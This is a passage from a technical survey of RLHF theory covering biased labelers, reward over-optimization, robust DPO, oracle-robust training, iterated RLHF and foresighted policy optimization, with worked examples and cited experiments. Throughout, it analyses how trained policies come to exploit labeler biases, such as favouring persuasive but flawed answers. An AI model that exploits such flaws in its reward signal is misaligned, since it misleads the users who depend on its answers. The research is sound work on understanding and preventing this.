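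An average can't replace the maximum because training affects which pairs the labeler compares. The policy moves towards responses the labeler prefers, including those it overrates most. A KL penalty slows this movement but doesn't change its direction. In the regularized game, flawed answers make up 3% of the equilibrium at β = 0.1, 82% at β = 0.02 and more than 99.9% at β = 0.01. These shares are lower than in the reward case at the same β only because a difference of 0.5 in reward corresponds to a lead of 0.12 in win rate.

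Lamparth and colleagues prove a related result about attempts to remove a bias. If a developer corrects a reward model for one feature, such as length, and checks the correction on a fixed set of responses, three outcomes can produce identical scores: the correction works, the policy switches to exploiting a different feature, or the correction goes too far and lowers true quality. Knowing the true reward of every response in the test set doesn't help, because the difference appears only in the newly trained policy's responses. The developer can tell the outcomes apart by also evaluating those responses and tracking several features at once. In a survey of 30 published correction methods, they found none that reported the necessary evidence.

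Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with a length penalty also produced such a failure. The model's answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the correction had caused both problems.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, derive another worst-case bound, for tasks that take several steps. In their model, labelers judge an action partly by what they expect the trained system to do afterwards. If the labeler misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained policy's total return falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ < 1 is the discount applied to each later step. When there are several errors, they set δ to the largest. But if the labeler overrates a bad action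 by δ and underrates the best one by δ in the same situation, the errors add up and the loss can be twice this bound. The limit in the reward case is max b − min b, rather than the largest single bias, for the same reason.

### What each family assumes about its oracle

A reward scores each response on its own, so it can't represent a bias that depends on the comparison, as when a labeler overlooks an error only if the other answer is badly written. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk model another case, a labeler whose reward depends on their state of mind. The recorded preferences are then an average over several Bradley-Terry models, which is generally not a Bradley-Terry model itself. The game-theoretic results cover both cases, as long as the average preferences stay the same from round to round.

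| | Hidden reward | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed form of the preferences | Bradley-Terry, with one fixed reward for each response | Any fixed win probabilities, if the order of the two answers doesn't matter |
| What "best" means | Highest score under the labeler's reward, with or without a KL penalty | No rival beats the policy more than half the time according to the labeler, apart from the effect of any KL penalty |
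| Biases that leave the theorem intact | Those that amount to a different reward | Also those that depend on the pair |
| Biases that violate its assumptions | Those that depend on the pair or change between rounds | Those that change between rounds |
| Greatest loss under the ideal oracle | max b − min b, in the regularized objective | ε, in win rate against the strongest rival, if there is no KL penalty |

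The equilibrium results therefore apply to more kinds of preferences, but they give no protection when those preferences are wrong. A reward bias b changes win probabilities by at most a quarter of its range, max b − min b, because the slope of the logistic function never exceeds 1/4. But a small change in win probability can correspond to a large change in reward. Raising a win rate from 99.9% to 99.99% changes the probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but it increases the implied reward difference by 2.3. Label errors that barely affect the game-theoretic bound can therefore have a large effect on reward-based training.

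### Should a convergence proof cover its target?

A convergence theorem shows that the training loop finds what the labels reward. One can argue that it isn't meant to show that the labels reward the right thing, which depends on how people collect them. This distinction is useful because a developer whose model gives flawed answers needs to know whether the training failed or the labels were wrong. If the theorem's conditions hold and the loop has converged, a better optimizer won't help, and the developer can look for the problem in the labels.

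The reply is correct, but it treats the choice of algorithm as independent of the quality of the labels. A weaker anchor raises the true reward when the labels are correct, and faster convergence and better exploration also help, but all three make the result worse with the biased labeler in the example. Suppose the reference policy gives the persuasive flawed answers only once in 270,000 samples. At β = 0.01, the labeler's best policy would still give them nearly always, but ordinary iterative DPO would probably never find them. XPO and ENPO deliberately search for rare responses that the labeler might prefer. Theorems that rank algorithms by how quickly they satisfy the labeler can therefore put the wrong one first. Ye and colleagues recognize the problem when they interpret the KL weight as a measure of trust in the oracle, but their theorem takes the weight as given.

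No algorithm can tell from labels alone that its target is wrong, because a labeler with bias b and true reward r⋆ produces exactly the same labels as an unbiased labeler with true reward r⋆ + b. In the example, persuasive answers are worth 0 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, while the alternative is worth 1 in both. The policy that minimizes the worst-case loss gives persuasive answers a third of the time, and it still falls short of the best policy by a third of a point in either case. Avoiding this loss requires information beyond the labels, or an assumption about the bias of the kind discussed under "Guarantees that make room for wrong labels".

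Bias that affects only some prompts can take many comparisons to detect. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) analyzes a labeler with a constant bias of ε on a fixed subset of prompts. Each comparison from that subset provides information about the bias proportional to ε², and comparisons from other prompts provide none. If the subset is 1% of prompts and ε is ten percentage points, it takes on the order of 10,000 comparisons to notice the bias, even for someone who knows what the correct labels look like. Training makes the problem worse if it increases the share of cases in which the labeler is wrong.

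It may not even be clear which labels are correct. Dandekar and colleagues argue that the best labels for training depend on what the trained system will be able to do. They tested this in a small simulated grid with cliffs, where the direct route to the goal passes close to the edge. When the agent took random steps half the time, labels from someone who assumed perfect control led to an average return of −8.45, while labels from someone who expected the randomness led to −7.36. Underestimating the agent also lowered returns. An agent with perfect control scored 7.92 with matching labels and 3.47 when the labeler expected random steps half the time.

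People's preferences respond to such expectations. Dandekar and colleagues showed each participant one video of a self-driving car either driving well or crashing, then asked them to compare pairs of other clips, all of which showed legal driving. The 46 participants who saw the crash chose the more cautious clip more often than the 46 who saw good driving. The effect was small but statistically significant.

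## Guarantees that make room for wrong labels

A guarantee about the ideal oracle needs an assumption about the labeler's errors, because labels alone cannot reveal a systematic bias. Theorists have assumed that wrong labels are few, that errors fade over time, that labels flip at a known random rate, or that no win probability is off by more than a fixed amount. Each assumption supports a guarantee, but none helps much against a persistent bias. Depending on the assumption, the bound on regret grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, the correction still ranks the wrong answer first, or the safest policy is one that has learned almost nothing.

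### A limited number of wrong labels

Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, treat wrong labels as the work of an adversary. In each round the learner picks two responses. The adversary sees the pair and the true label and may flip the label, but at most C times in T rounds. It can choose which labels to flip, so the model covers a labeler whose errors all favor flattery, as long as there are no more than C of them. True labels depend on a reward that is linear in d known features, and regret adds up how far the rewards of both responses fall short of the best response's reward.

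A wrong label does the most harm in a comparison unlike any earlier one, because few other labels contradict it. Di and colleagues' algorithm, RCDB, gives such labels less weight. The weight of a label is

w = min{1, α/√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)}.

The square root is the measure of uncertainty from Xiong and colleagues' exploration bonus, except that v is now the difference between the features of two single responses. With these weights, one wrong label can shift the estimate by at most α, measured relative to the estimate's own uncertainty, and C wrong labels by at most αC. RCDB makes α proportional to 1/C, so the total shift stays about as large as ordinary statistical error. The price is that a larger C means less weight on unfamiliar comparisons, and the learner needs more of them. Up to logarithmic factors, regret is of order

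(d√T + dC)/κ,

where κ is the smallest slope of the function that turns reward differences into win probabilities. In a million rounds, 1,000 wrong labels therefore add about as much regret as learning from correct labels does. This is a real advance. The first robust algorithms for ordinary bandits had regret proportional to C√T, which in the same case is no guarantee at all.

Di and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better in general. Suppose one of d responses has a reward of 1/4 and the rest have 0, and the win probability is 1/2 plus the reward difference. The good response then beats each of the others 75% of the time, and comparisons among the others are coin flips. The adversary replaces the label with a coin flip the first C times the good response is compared. Until then, every label is a coin flip, whichever response is the good one. Each round compares two responses,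 so after dC/4 rounds there have been dC/2 appearances, and at most half of the responses can have appeared C times. If the good response is in the other half, the labels contain no information about which response it is, and nearly all the rounds have compared responses with zero reward. With d = 100 and C = 1,000, that means 25,000 rounds and a regret of about 12,000.

A systematic bias produces errors at a steady rate, so C grows in proportion to T, and so does the term dC/κ. The bound on average regret therefore never falls to zero. In the earlier example with 1% flawed but persuasive answers, the bias raises the rate at which the labeler picks a flawed answer over a sound one from 27% to 62%. Such pairs make up 2% of comparisons, so the bias changes about 0.7% of all labels. With 100 features and κ at 1/4, the largest slope the logistic function allows, dC/κ is of order 2.8T. The two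 responses together can fall short by at most 2 points per round in this example, so regret cannot exceed 2T and the bound adds no information. The lower bound also shows that no algorithm can keep regret below linear against every adversary of this kind.

The 0.7% rate applies only at the start of training. If training makes half of the answers flawed, half of all pairs contain one flawed and one unflawed answer, and the bias changes 18% of the labels.

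RCDB must also know C in advance. A developer who doesn't know it can set a threshold, but if the actual number of wrong labels exceeds the threshold, the guarantee falls back to regret of order T. A high threshold raises the regret bound even when every label is right. Di and colleagues cite an earlier proof for linear bandits that an algorithm cannot learn at nearly the best possible speed from clean data and also keep regret below linear when far more than √T observations are corrupt. The natural threshold is therefore √T, which allows one wrong label in a thousand when T is a million. Estimates of annotation noise start at about 5%. (A purely random part of that noise need not count towards C, because one can build it into the win probabilities.)

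Wrong labels weaken the guarantee even more when rewards can differ widely. For the logistic function, 1/κ grows exponentially with the largest possible reward difference, and it is at least 405 if rewards can differ by up to six points. A second algorithm, RCDB-S, removes this factor from the leading √T term but not from the term that contains C. The adversary can reserve its flips for pairs with very different rewards, where a wrong label has the most influence on the estimated reward.

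### Errors that fade

An adversary may be too pessimistic a model of a person who is still learning what they like. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, assume that the labeler's errors shrink with experience. In round t the labeler picks y over y' with probability

σ(u(y) − u(y') + c_t(y, y')), where |c_t(y, y')| ≤ K t^(a−1).

Here u is the true utility, c_t is the error, K is a constant, and a lies between 0 and 1. A smaller a means the error fades faster. A constant reward bias is the case a = 1, with c_t equal to the difference in bias between the two responses.

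Cheng and colleagues prove that in some problems every learner has regret of at least order d·max(√T, T^a), even if it knows a. Their algorithm, a form of mirror descent, matches this rate up to logarithmic factors. If the labeler's error halves each time the number of comparisons quadruples (a = 1/2), the error doesn't change the growth rate of regret. If it halves only when the number grows sixteenfold (a = 3/4), regret after a million comparisons is of order 32,000d instead of 1,000d. For a above 1/2, average regret falls at the same rate as the labeler's error, so it doesn't fall at all if the error stays constant.

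Cheng and colleagues asked whether fading errors are easier to handle than arbitrary ones with the same total. Their lower bound suggests not, since it has the same order as the bounds for arbitrary corruption. They call this only a hint, because the settings differ. In theirs, which was motivated by recommender systems that represent each item as a vector of numbers, actions vary continuously. Utility is also strongly concave, meaning it has a single peak and falls away ever more steeply from it.

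The assumption that errors fade comes from studies in which people refined their preferences while using a system. It suits a single user who is still discovering their own taste, but practice may not stop a labeler from preferring long answers, and a labeling company may replace experienced raters with new ones. Errors may also grow if the policy's answers become harder to check.

### A known rate of random flips

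When labels flip at random with a known probability ε, a developer can correct for the flips without knowing which labels are wrong. Robust DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues proposed in 2024, does this with the reweighted loss from the first section.

Let L⁺ be the DPO loss with the pair in its true order and L⁻ the loss with the order reversed. A correctly recorded label contributes [(1 − ε)L⁺ − εL⁻]/(1 − 2ε), and a flipped one contributes [(1 − ε)L⁻ − εL⁺]/(1 − 2ε). The first case has probability 1 − ε and the second ε. In the average the L⁻ terms cancel, which leaves

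L⁺ [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε) = L⁺.

So on average, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. Dividing by 1 − 2ε increases its variance, so the learner needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is about 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

The correction fails when errors depend on content. In terms of win rates, it turns an observed rate q into

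p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

For any ε below one half, p is above 50% exactly when q is, so the correction can widen a narrow lead but can't change which answer leads. With the persuasive answers, the labeler's choices on mixed pairs look as if 76% of the correct labels had been flipped. Other pairs are unaffected, so the average flip rate is about 1.5%. Correcting every pair for that average makes matters slightly worse, raising the flawed answer's win rate from 62.2% to 62.6%, when the ideal rate is 27%.

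The formula would give the right answer if the developer used rates of 76% for mixed pairs and zero for the others, but a developer who knew those rates would already know where the labeler fails and how often.

### Training for the worst plausible oracle

Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, assume a limit on the size of the errors instead of their number or cause. If the labeler's preferences are P̃, their uncertainty set contains every oracle P with

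|P(y ≻ y' | x) − P̃(y ≻ y' | x)| ≤ ρ for every prompt and every pair.

The ideal oracle may be any member of this set, so the policy trains against the member that gives it the highest loss. The loss comes from SAIL, an online version of DPO that draws both responses from the current policy.

One would expect the search for the worst oracle to be difficult, but it has an exact solution. For a pair of responses, define the log-ratio score

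h = log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) − log(π(y'|x)/π0(y'|x)).

The loss is −log σ(βh) if y wins and −log σ(−βh) if y' wins, and the two differ by βh. The expected loss is a straight line in the win probability, so it is highest at one end of the permitted interval. The worst oracle therefore moves every win probability by the full ρ in whichever direction hurts, which adds ρβ|h| to the loss on that pair. Averaged over pairs from the current policy,

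robust loss = ordinary loss + ρβ E|h|.

To see what the penalty does, suppose the set of pairs is fixed and the learner can fit each one separately. The ordinary loss is smallest when σ(βh) equals the labeler's win rate. With the penalty, the loss is smallest when σ(βh) is ρ closer to 50% than the win rate, and h is zero for any win rate within ρ of 50%. With ρ = 0.05, the learner treats a 62% preference as 57% and a 54% preference as a tie.

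This works well against a small bias spread over many pairs, but a large bias on a few pairs requires a large ρ on every pair. The labeler who favors persuasive answers is off by 35 points on mixed pairs. With ρ = 0.35, the learner ignores every preference weaker than 85% to 15%. That includes the labeler's wrong preference for flawed answers, but it would also include a correct 73% preference for sound ones. The policy therefore stays at the reference, as if it had not been trained, and 1% of its answers are flawed, compared with 60% after ordinary training with β = 0.1.

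#### What the convergence theorem promises

The formula for the robust loss holds for any policy whose response probabilities one can compute, including a large language model. The convergence theorem of Li and colleagues covers only policies in which the log-probability of a response is linear in known features, up to normalization, with a finite set of responses and bounded features and parameters. It also assumes that the ordinary loss is smooth and that the labeler's win rates all stay more than ρ away from 0 and 1, which excludes comparisons with a practically certain winner.

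Each step of the algorithm draws pairs from the current policy, gets labels, and follows the gradient of both terms, including the policy's effect on which pairs it produces. Because |h| has a kink at zero, Li and colleagues measure progress by the gradient of a smoothed version of the robust loss. The expected square of this gradient falls below ε after about 1/ε² labels. The algorithm returns a policy picked at random from the run. By the theorem, this policy is close to a point where the robust loss is nearly flat, though not necessarily at its lowest.

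A low robust loss also doesn't guarantee a good policy. Li and colleagues show that the penalty isn't convex, using an example in which the reference policy gives two responses equally often. The penalty factor E|h| is zero at the reference, rises to a peak of about 0.45 when the policy gives one response 82% of the time, then falls to 0.07 at 99.3%. It falls because a policy that nearly always gives the same response rarely produces two different ones to compare, so a wrong oracle has little to misjudge. In the limit, a policy that always gives the worse response has the same robust loss as the reference, ln 2 (about 0.693).

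If the ideal oracle lies in the uncertainty set, the robust loss is an upper bound on the loss under the ideal oracle. But that loss measures how well the policy's implied rewards predict preferences between its own responses, not how often the policy would beat a rival or how far its reward falls short of the best.

#### A test with a known bias

Li and colleagues tested the method on a small simulated problem with 12 candidate responses per prompt and a policy with seven parameters. The labels favored a stylistic feature whenever it conflicted with the true reward, with an error of at most 7.5 percentage points in the main test. They set the robust method's radius to exactly this maximum error. The last row of the table follows from the formula because h is zero for the reference policy.

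| Policy | Loss under the ideal oracle | Loss under the worst oracle | Average of \|h\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAIL | 0.6923 | 0.6960 | 0.4928 |
| Robust SAIL | 0.6931 | 0.6932 | 0.0025 |
| SAIL with an added KL penalty | 0.6930 | 0.6933 | 0.0385 |
| Reference policy, untrained | 0.6931 | 0.6931 | 0 |

Li and colleagues' robust policy seems to have learned almost nothing, since its results are almost identical to those of the reference policy. They present its flat loss across oracles as a success, and it did have a lower worst-case loss than ordinary training with all ten random seeds. But ordinary training on the biased labels did slightly better under the ideal oracle, and the robust policy overtook it only when the evaluation moved about 23% of the way from the ideal oracle to the worst one. A tuned KL penalty had almost the same effect as the robust method, which supports Ye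 and colleagues' view of the KL weight as a measure of trust in the oracle.

The outcome therefore depends on the choice of ρ. Li and colleagues chose it with a validation score that used the ideal oracle, which a real developer doesn't have. When they instead allowed a loss of at most 0.001 in true reward, the selected radius in the same experiment was 40 times smaller. They describe the choice as a matter of risk tolerance and suggest disagreement among annotators as one guide. Disagreement doesn't reveal a bias that the annotators share, and Li and colleagues warn that a set that is too narrow or wrongly centered can preserve undesirable preferences.

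### Labelers who misjudge the model

Some labeling errors have causes that developers can address, such as the mistaken expectations about the trained system that Dandekar and colleagues study. They bound the resulting loss by δ/(1 − γ), which can be large. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, misjudging one action by δ = 0.1 can cause a loss of up to 10.

The bound compares the trained policy with the best policy that any labeling of the same pairs could produce. If the pairs leave out the situations that matter, even that best policy may be poor. The proof also assumes noiseless labels, training that makes the policy follow every label, and a policy that stores a separate choice for each situation. In a neural network, a wrong label about one situation can change behavior in others, and Dandekar and colleagues leave that case open.

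The proof also has a gap. It measures the labeler's error from an ideal belief and treats that belief as containing the true value of every action. But under the paper's definition, any belief that leads to the best labels is ideal, and labels depend only on which action ranks higher, so an ideal belief can have the wrong values.

For example, suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky action that leads to a second move, where it wins or loses one point. The trained agent always loses the second move, so with γ = 0.9 the risky action is worth −0.9. Anyone who puts the chance of losing above 50% prefers the safe action, so all such beliefs are ideal. A labeler who puts the chance at 49% prefers the risky action, but differs from the nearest ideal belief by about 0.02. The bound on the loss is then about 0.2, but the actual loss is 0.9. Measuring δ from the true value of the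 action fixes the problem here, because δ is then about 0.92 and the bound is about 9.

Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling labelers about the system's known limitations and showing them its current behavior before each round of labeling. They recommend a representative sample, since a developer who picked the examples could steer the labels. If this worked, labeler error would shrink over time, as Cheng and colleagues assume. The evidence so far is weak. In the study with driving videos, neither people shown a crash nor people shown good driving differed significantly from people shown no video. The analysis used only answers that participants were extremely confident in, and the study didn't test whether such videos make labels more accurate.

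### Knowing where the labels fail

In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) argues that a bias confined to some prompts is hard to overcome unless a signal marks those prompts. The claim is plausible, but the proof doesn't establish it.

The proof uses two worlds that differ only on the hard prompts, which make up a share s of all prompts. On these prompts, the better answer in one world is the worse answer in the other. Labels on hard prompts favor the better answer with probability 1/2 + ε in the first world and 1/2 − ε in the second, and labels on all other prompts are coin flips. Gaikwad concludes that a learner needs on the order of 1/(sε²) comparisons to tell which world it is in, and that marking the hard prompts solves the problem because the learner can then take a majority vote on them.

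But suppose there are two answers, and A is better in the first world while B is better in the second. If labels favor A with probability 1/2 + ε in both worlds, they are correct with that probability in the first and with probability 1/2 − ε in the second. The labels have the same distribution in both worlds, so no number of them is enough to tell the worlds apart. The majority vote favors A in both, which is wrong in the second.

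Gaikwad's calculation works only if the labels differ between the worlds, for instance because they favor the truly better answer in both. The labeler is then right in both worlds, and there is no bias to overcome. Even in that case, the lower bound without the marker and the upper bound with it have the same order, 1/(sε²), so they don't show that the marker helps. Gaikwad outlines simulations but reports no results from them. (The previous section's figure of 10,000 comparisons is unaffected, because it concerns someone who knows what correct labels look like.)

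A marker can still save labeling work, since people need to judge only the marked prompts. If 1% of prompts are hard and ε = 0.1, the majority vote needs about 115 labels to cut the expected loss to a tenth, though finding that many hard prompts requires going through about 11,500 prompts. But the two identical worlds show that the developer has to know both where the labeler fails and in which direction the labels err.

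A few trusted labels on the right pairs can supply this. In the example with persuasive answers, about 20 comparisons of a flawed answer with a sound one, judged by the ideal oracle, would usually be enough to show that the sound answer is better. Without a marker for suspicious answers, a developer would need trusted labels on about 1,000 random pairs from the reference policy to include 20 of these mixed pairs. With a marker, 20 labels are enough. If the marker catches only half of the mixed pairs, the developer has to search twice as many pairs but label no more of them. The trusted labels could come from a program that runs tests, or from an expert with more time than the usual labeler. They are hardest to get when no one available can judge the policy's answers.

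## Does retraining on the policy's own outputs repair the error?

In experiments with correct labels, retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses repairs many of its errors, especially if the developer keeps all earlier labels and restarts the policy from the base model. But repeated retraining can also converge to a poor policy that the reward model scores accurately, or fail to converge. If the labeler is biased, a reward model that fits the labels better also reproduces the bias more closely.

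### Four rounds with a correct labeler

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of training a policy against an imperfect reward model for a single round. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels. As a policy trained against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score eventually fell, which is called reward over-optimization. Larger proxies and more labels reduced over-optimization, but the size of the policy did not change the shape of the gold-score curve.

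*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) extended this design to four rounds. In each round, a policy with 410 million parameters wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled them. A new proxy with 70 million parameters trained on these labels, and the policy then trained against the proxy for 6,000 steps of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

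The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, and the policies improved. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the base model passed about 200. In the fourth round, policies at the same distance still had positive scores if they had restarted from the base model. But for most methods the gains became small after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained in every configuration. Average scores also understated the disagreement. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, the mismatch grew again at high divergence in every round.

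A divergence of 200 means that a typical response is about e²⁰⁰ times as probable under the trained policy as under the base model. Because the KL weight was 0.0001, the penalty for this divergence subtracted only 0.02 points from the reward. The experiment therefore tests repair with almost no constraint keeping the policy near the base model, the setting in which over-optimization should be at its worst.

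Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, most clearly at divergences between 50 and 200. Part of the advantage may come from quantity, because by the fourth round the pooled data contained four times as many comparisons as the first round's. A single round with 4,000 labels on the base model's responses would separate the effect of quantity from that of fresh labels, but the experiment did not include one. The runs that used only the newest 1,000 labels are better evidence for fresh labels, because they clearly outperformed the first round with the same amount of data.

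Pooling makes the reward model take longer to train with every round. Wolf and colleagues looked for faster ways to preserve what earlier reward models had learned. Averaging the scores or the parameters of successive reward models did little better than using the latest one. With reward models of 160 million parameters, however, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score each came close to pooling by the fourth round.

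The policy's starting point also mattered. Restarting from the base model in every round was the most reliable choice, and Anthropic's researchers did the same when they introduced iterated RLHF in 2022. Runs that continued from the latest policy over-optimized again in the second round. Their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, while runs that chose their data in the same way but restarted the policy kept improving. When each round started partway between the previous starting point and the latest policy, scores improved on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

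Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's responses. Less varied responses would also make new labels less useful, as when iterative DPO never samples the better response. Versions of iterative DPO that continue training from the latest policy may also lose variety, although these experiments used PPO and a separate reward model.

The gold reward model defines both the labels and the true quality, so the labels are correct by construction. The experiment therefore shows that more rounds can correct a reward model's errors about its labeler, but it can't test whether they correct the labeler's own errors about quality. If the labeler is biased, learning its preferences more accurately can do harm. In the earlier example, 1% of the base model's answers are flawed, and the labeler prefers them to sound ones 62% of the time. A thousand pairs from the base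 model contain about 20 with one answer of each kind, and there is about a 9% chance that most of those 20 labels favor the sound answer. If training then raises the share of flawed answers to 60%, the next thousand pairs contain about 480 such comparisons, and the reward model is practically certain to learn the wrong preference.

### A stable loop with a poor policy

Wolf and colleagues relate their loop to performative prediction, a theory that Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced in 2020 for models that change the data they predict. A traffic forecast, for instance, can change which roads drivers take. A reward model has a similar effect, because the policy trained on it produces the next responses to be scored.

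Let D(φ) be the distribution of responses from a policy trained against a reward model with parameters φ. The reward model is performatively stable if retraining it on D(φ) gives φ back. It is performatively optimal if no other parameters φ′ have a lower loss on D(φ′) than φ has on D(φ). A stable model may not be optimal, because retraining treats the current data as fixed, while the definition of optimality accounts for how the data change with the model. Repeated retraining can therefore settle on a stable model that is not optimal.

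Retraining isn't guaranteed to converge to a stable point either. The theorem by Perdomo and colleagues requires a smooth, strongly convex loss and data that change only a little when the model changes a little. Wolf and colleagues point out that policy optimization generally violates the last condition, since a small change in the reward model can produce a very different best policy.

They also suggest that a stable reward model would no longer be over-optimized. That is true in the sense that the model predicts the labels on its own policy's responses as well as it can, but the policy may still be poor. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) proves this for a reward model that is linear in a response's features. A case with one feature shows the mechanism.

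Suppose answers differ only in their amount of detail y, and their true quality is

U(y) = 10 exp(−0.3(y − 2)²),

which peaks at 10 when y = 2. The reward model can learn only a slope w, so it scores an answer as wy. The policy chooses the y that maximizes wy − βy²/2, where the second term plays the part of the KL penalty and β is 0.2. Its choice is y = w/β. A correct label then shows the true quality of that answer, and a small update moves w towards the slope that would have predicted it.

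Starting from a small positive slope, the loop climbs past the best answer and settles at y ≈ 3.96, where the true quality is 3.1. The reward model also predicts 3.1 there, so labeling more of the policy's answers reveals no error. At y = 2 it predicts 1.6 when the true quality is 10, but the policy no longer gives such answers. The reward model is performatively optimal here because its error on its own data is zero. Accurate predictions about the policy's responses therefore don't guarantee a good policy.

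Larger updates would not help. If the reward model fitted each new label completely, the loop would jump from y = 2 to y = 25, where the true quality is close to zero.

### The missing part of the gradient

Gauthier and colleagues trace this failure to a term that ordinary training leaves out. Let θ be the policy's parameters. The policy maximizes J(θ, φ), the learned reward minus the KL penalty, while the reward model minimizes a loss L(θ, φ) on labels for the policy's responses. If φ*(θ) is the reward model that retraining would produce, then a policy that took retraining into account would maximize J(θ, φ*(θ)). By the chain rule, the gradient of this objective is

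dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ).

The first term is the usual policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second is the policy's effect on the next reward model, multiplied by the effect of that change on the policy's reward.

To find the influence, note that the retrained reward model minimizes its loss, so ∂L/∂φ = 0 for every θ. Differentiating this condition with respect to θ gives

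(∂²L/∂φ²)(dφ*/dθ) + ∂²L/∂φ∂θ = 0,

and therefore dφ*/dθ = −(∂²L/∂φ²)⁻¹ ∂²L/∂φ∂θ.

In the example, retraining on an answer y would produce the slope w* = U(y)/y. The full gradient is the sum of the usual term, w − 0.2y, and the influence term, y · dw*/dy. Ordinary training stops at the stable point y ≈ 3.96, where the usual term is zero. The influence term there is about −4.5, so the full gradient points towards less detail. A policy that followed both terms would settle at y ≈ 1.9, where the true quality is 9.99.

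Looking ahead helps because retraining stops the policy from gaining reward through overrated answers. Suppose a reward model includes an adjustable constant and is fit to scores for single responses by squared error. After retraining, its average error on the policy's responses is zero, so the policy's expected reward equals its true expected quality. This equality doesn't hold exactly for comparisons, which reveal only differences in reward. But Gauthier and colleagues show that the gradient splits in the same way under the Bradley-Terry model.

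Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds an approximation of the missing term to the reward. With squared error, the addition is

−γ (r − U) ‖∇r‖²,

where r is the learned score of a response, U is its true score, γ sets the strength of the correction, and ‖∇r‖ measures how sensitive the learned score is to the reward model's parameters. The correction lowers the reward of overrated responses and raises that of underrated ones. Since U is usually unknown, a second version estimates the error from the reward model's latest update. If the update lowered a response's score, the response was probably overrated.

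The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, which is generally not true of neural networks. Gauthier and colleagues found negative curvature at all 81 points they checked in the training of a small network. The approximate correction still pointed in almost the same direction as the correction that uses the inverse second derivatives, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96.

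A biased labeler would make the correction introduce errors instead of removing them, because U would then be the labeler's score. The labeler in the earlier example gives persuasive flawed answers 1.5 instead of 0. If the reward model correctly scored such an answer 0, FPO would treat the score as too low and make the answer more attractive.

### What makes the loop collapse

Gauthier and colleagues first tested FPO in two simulations where true quality was known and FPO was given the true scores. In the first, responses had 50 features, of which only three were meant to matter, and the reward model was linear. Under ordinary iterative training, the policy increasingly exploited the other 47 features, and true quality fell. With FPO, the policy came close to the best response. The second simulation used ten features and a small neural network as the reward model. Ordinary training first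 approached the best response and then drifted away, while FPO converged to it.

The second simulation also suggests a simpler remedy, a larger reward model. Widening the model's two hidden layers from 32 to 256 units each largely eliminated the collapse under ordinary, uncorrected training. This fits the earlier case in which a reward model that saw only length could not rank a medium-length answer first.

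Keeping old data helped as well. Increasing the number of recent samples in memory from 1 to 500 did not reliably prevent the collapse, but keeping the complete history brought the policy close to the best response. Wolf and colleagues likewise found pooling to be the best choice, even though their study supports the hopeful view and this one the doubtful view. Old labels preserve information about responses that the policy has stopped giving, which is exactly what the reward model in the example with detail lacked. (With a single slope, though, even the full history would not let it represent the peak.)

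For a test with language models, Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B for 500 steps. At each step, the policy wrote eight answers to a prompt and learned to imitate the one with the highest score, with or without the FPO correction. They trained only the last layer of the reward model, which kept its capacity low. A frozen copy of the starting model supplied the labels, and an answer's true score depended on its probability under this copy. The labels were therefore correct by construction here too.

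A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters then judged the trained models' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

| Comparison with ordinary iterative training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties | Win rate with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true scores | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% | 61.3% |
| FPO with estimated errors | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% | 52.5% |

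The first version uses the frozen model to select an answer, which a developer with costly human labels could rarely afford. The second version selects answers without it and has a small advantage. Its estimates had the right sign about 93% of the time, so the weaker result is probably due more to the size of the corrections than to their direction. Each version was trained only once, so the statistical tests cover variation between questions but not between training runs.

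It is also unclear why the answers improved. The true score rewards text that the starting model would be likely to write, which is a poor measure of truthfulness. The correction may have worked mainly by keeping the policy close to the starting model, much as a KL penalty would. The experiment doesn't include a comparison with the untrained model, which could test this explanation. Caution may also have played a part, since the judge's instructions penalized confident falsehoods and the first version sometimes declined to answer, for example when asked what percentage of the brain people use.

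### How sampling can repair a ranking

Unlimited correct labels and a perfect fit would remove the errors discussed so far, but two choices would still affect the outcome: which responses the labeler compares, and which reference the policy stays close to. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyze both choices for IPO with exact win rates. With β as the KL weight, the inverse of the paper's own β, their update is

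π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^α π0(y)^(1−α) exp(P(y ≻ μ_t)/β), where μ_t = λπ_t + (1 − λ)μ0.

The number α sets how closely the reference follows the policy. At α = 0 the reference stays fixed, and at α = 1 it is always the latest policy. A fraction λ of the compared responses come from the current policy, and the rest come from a fixed distribution μ0.

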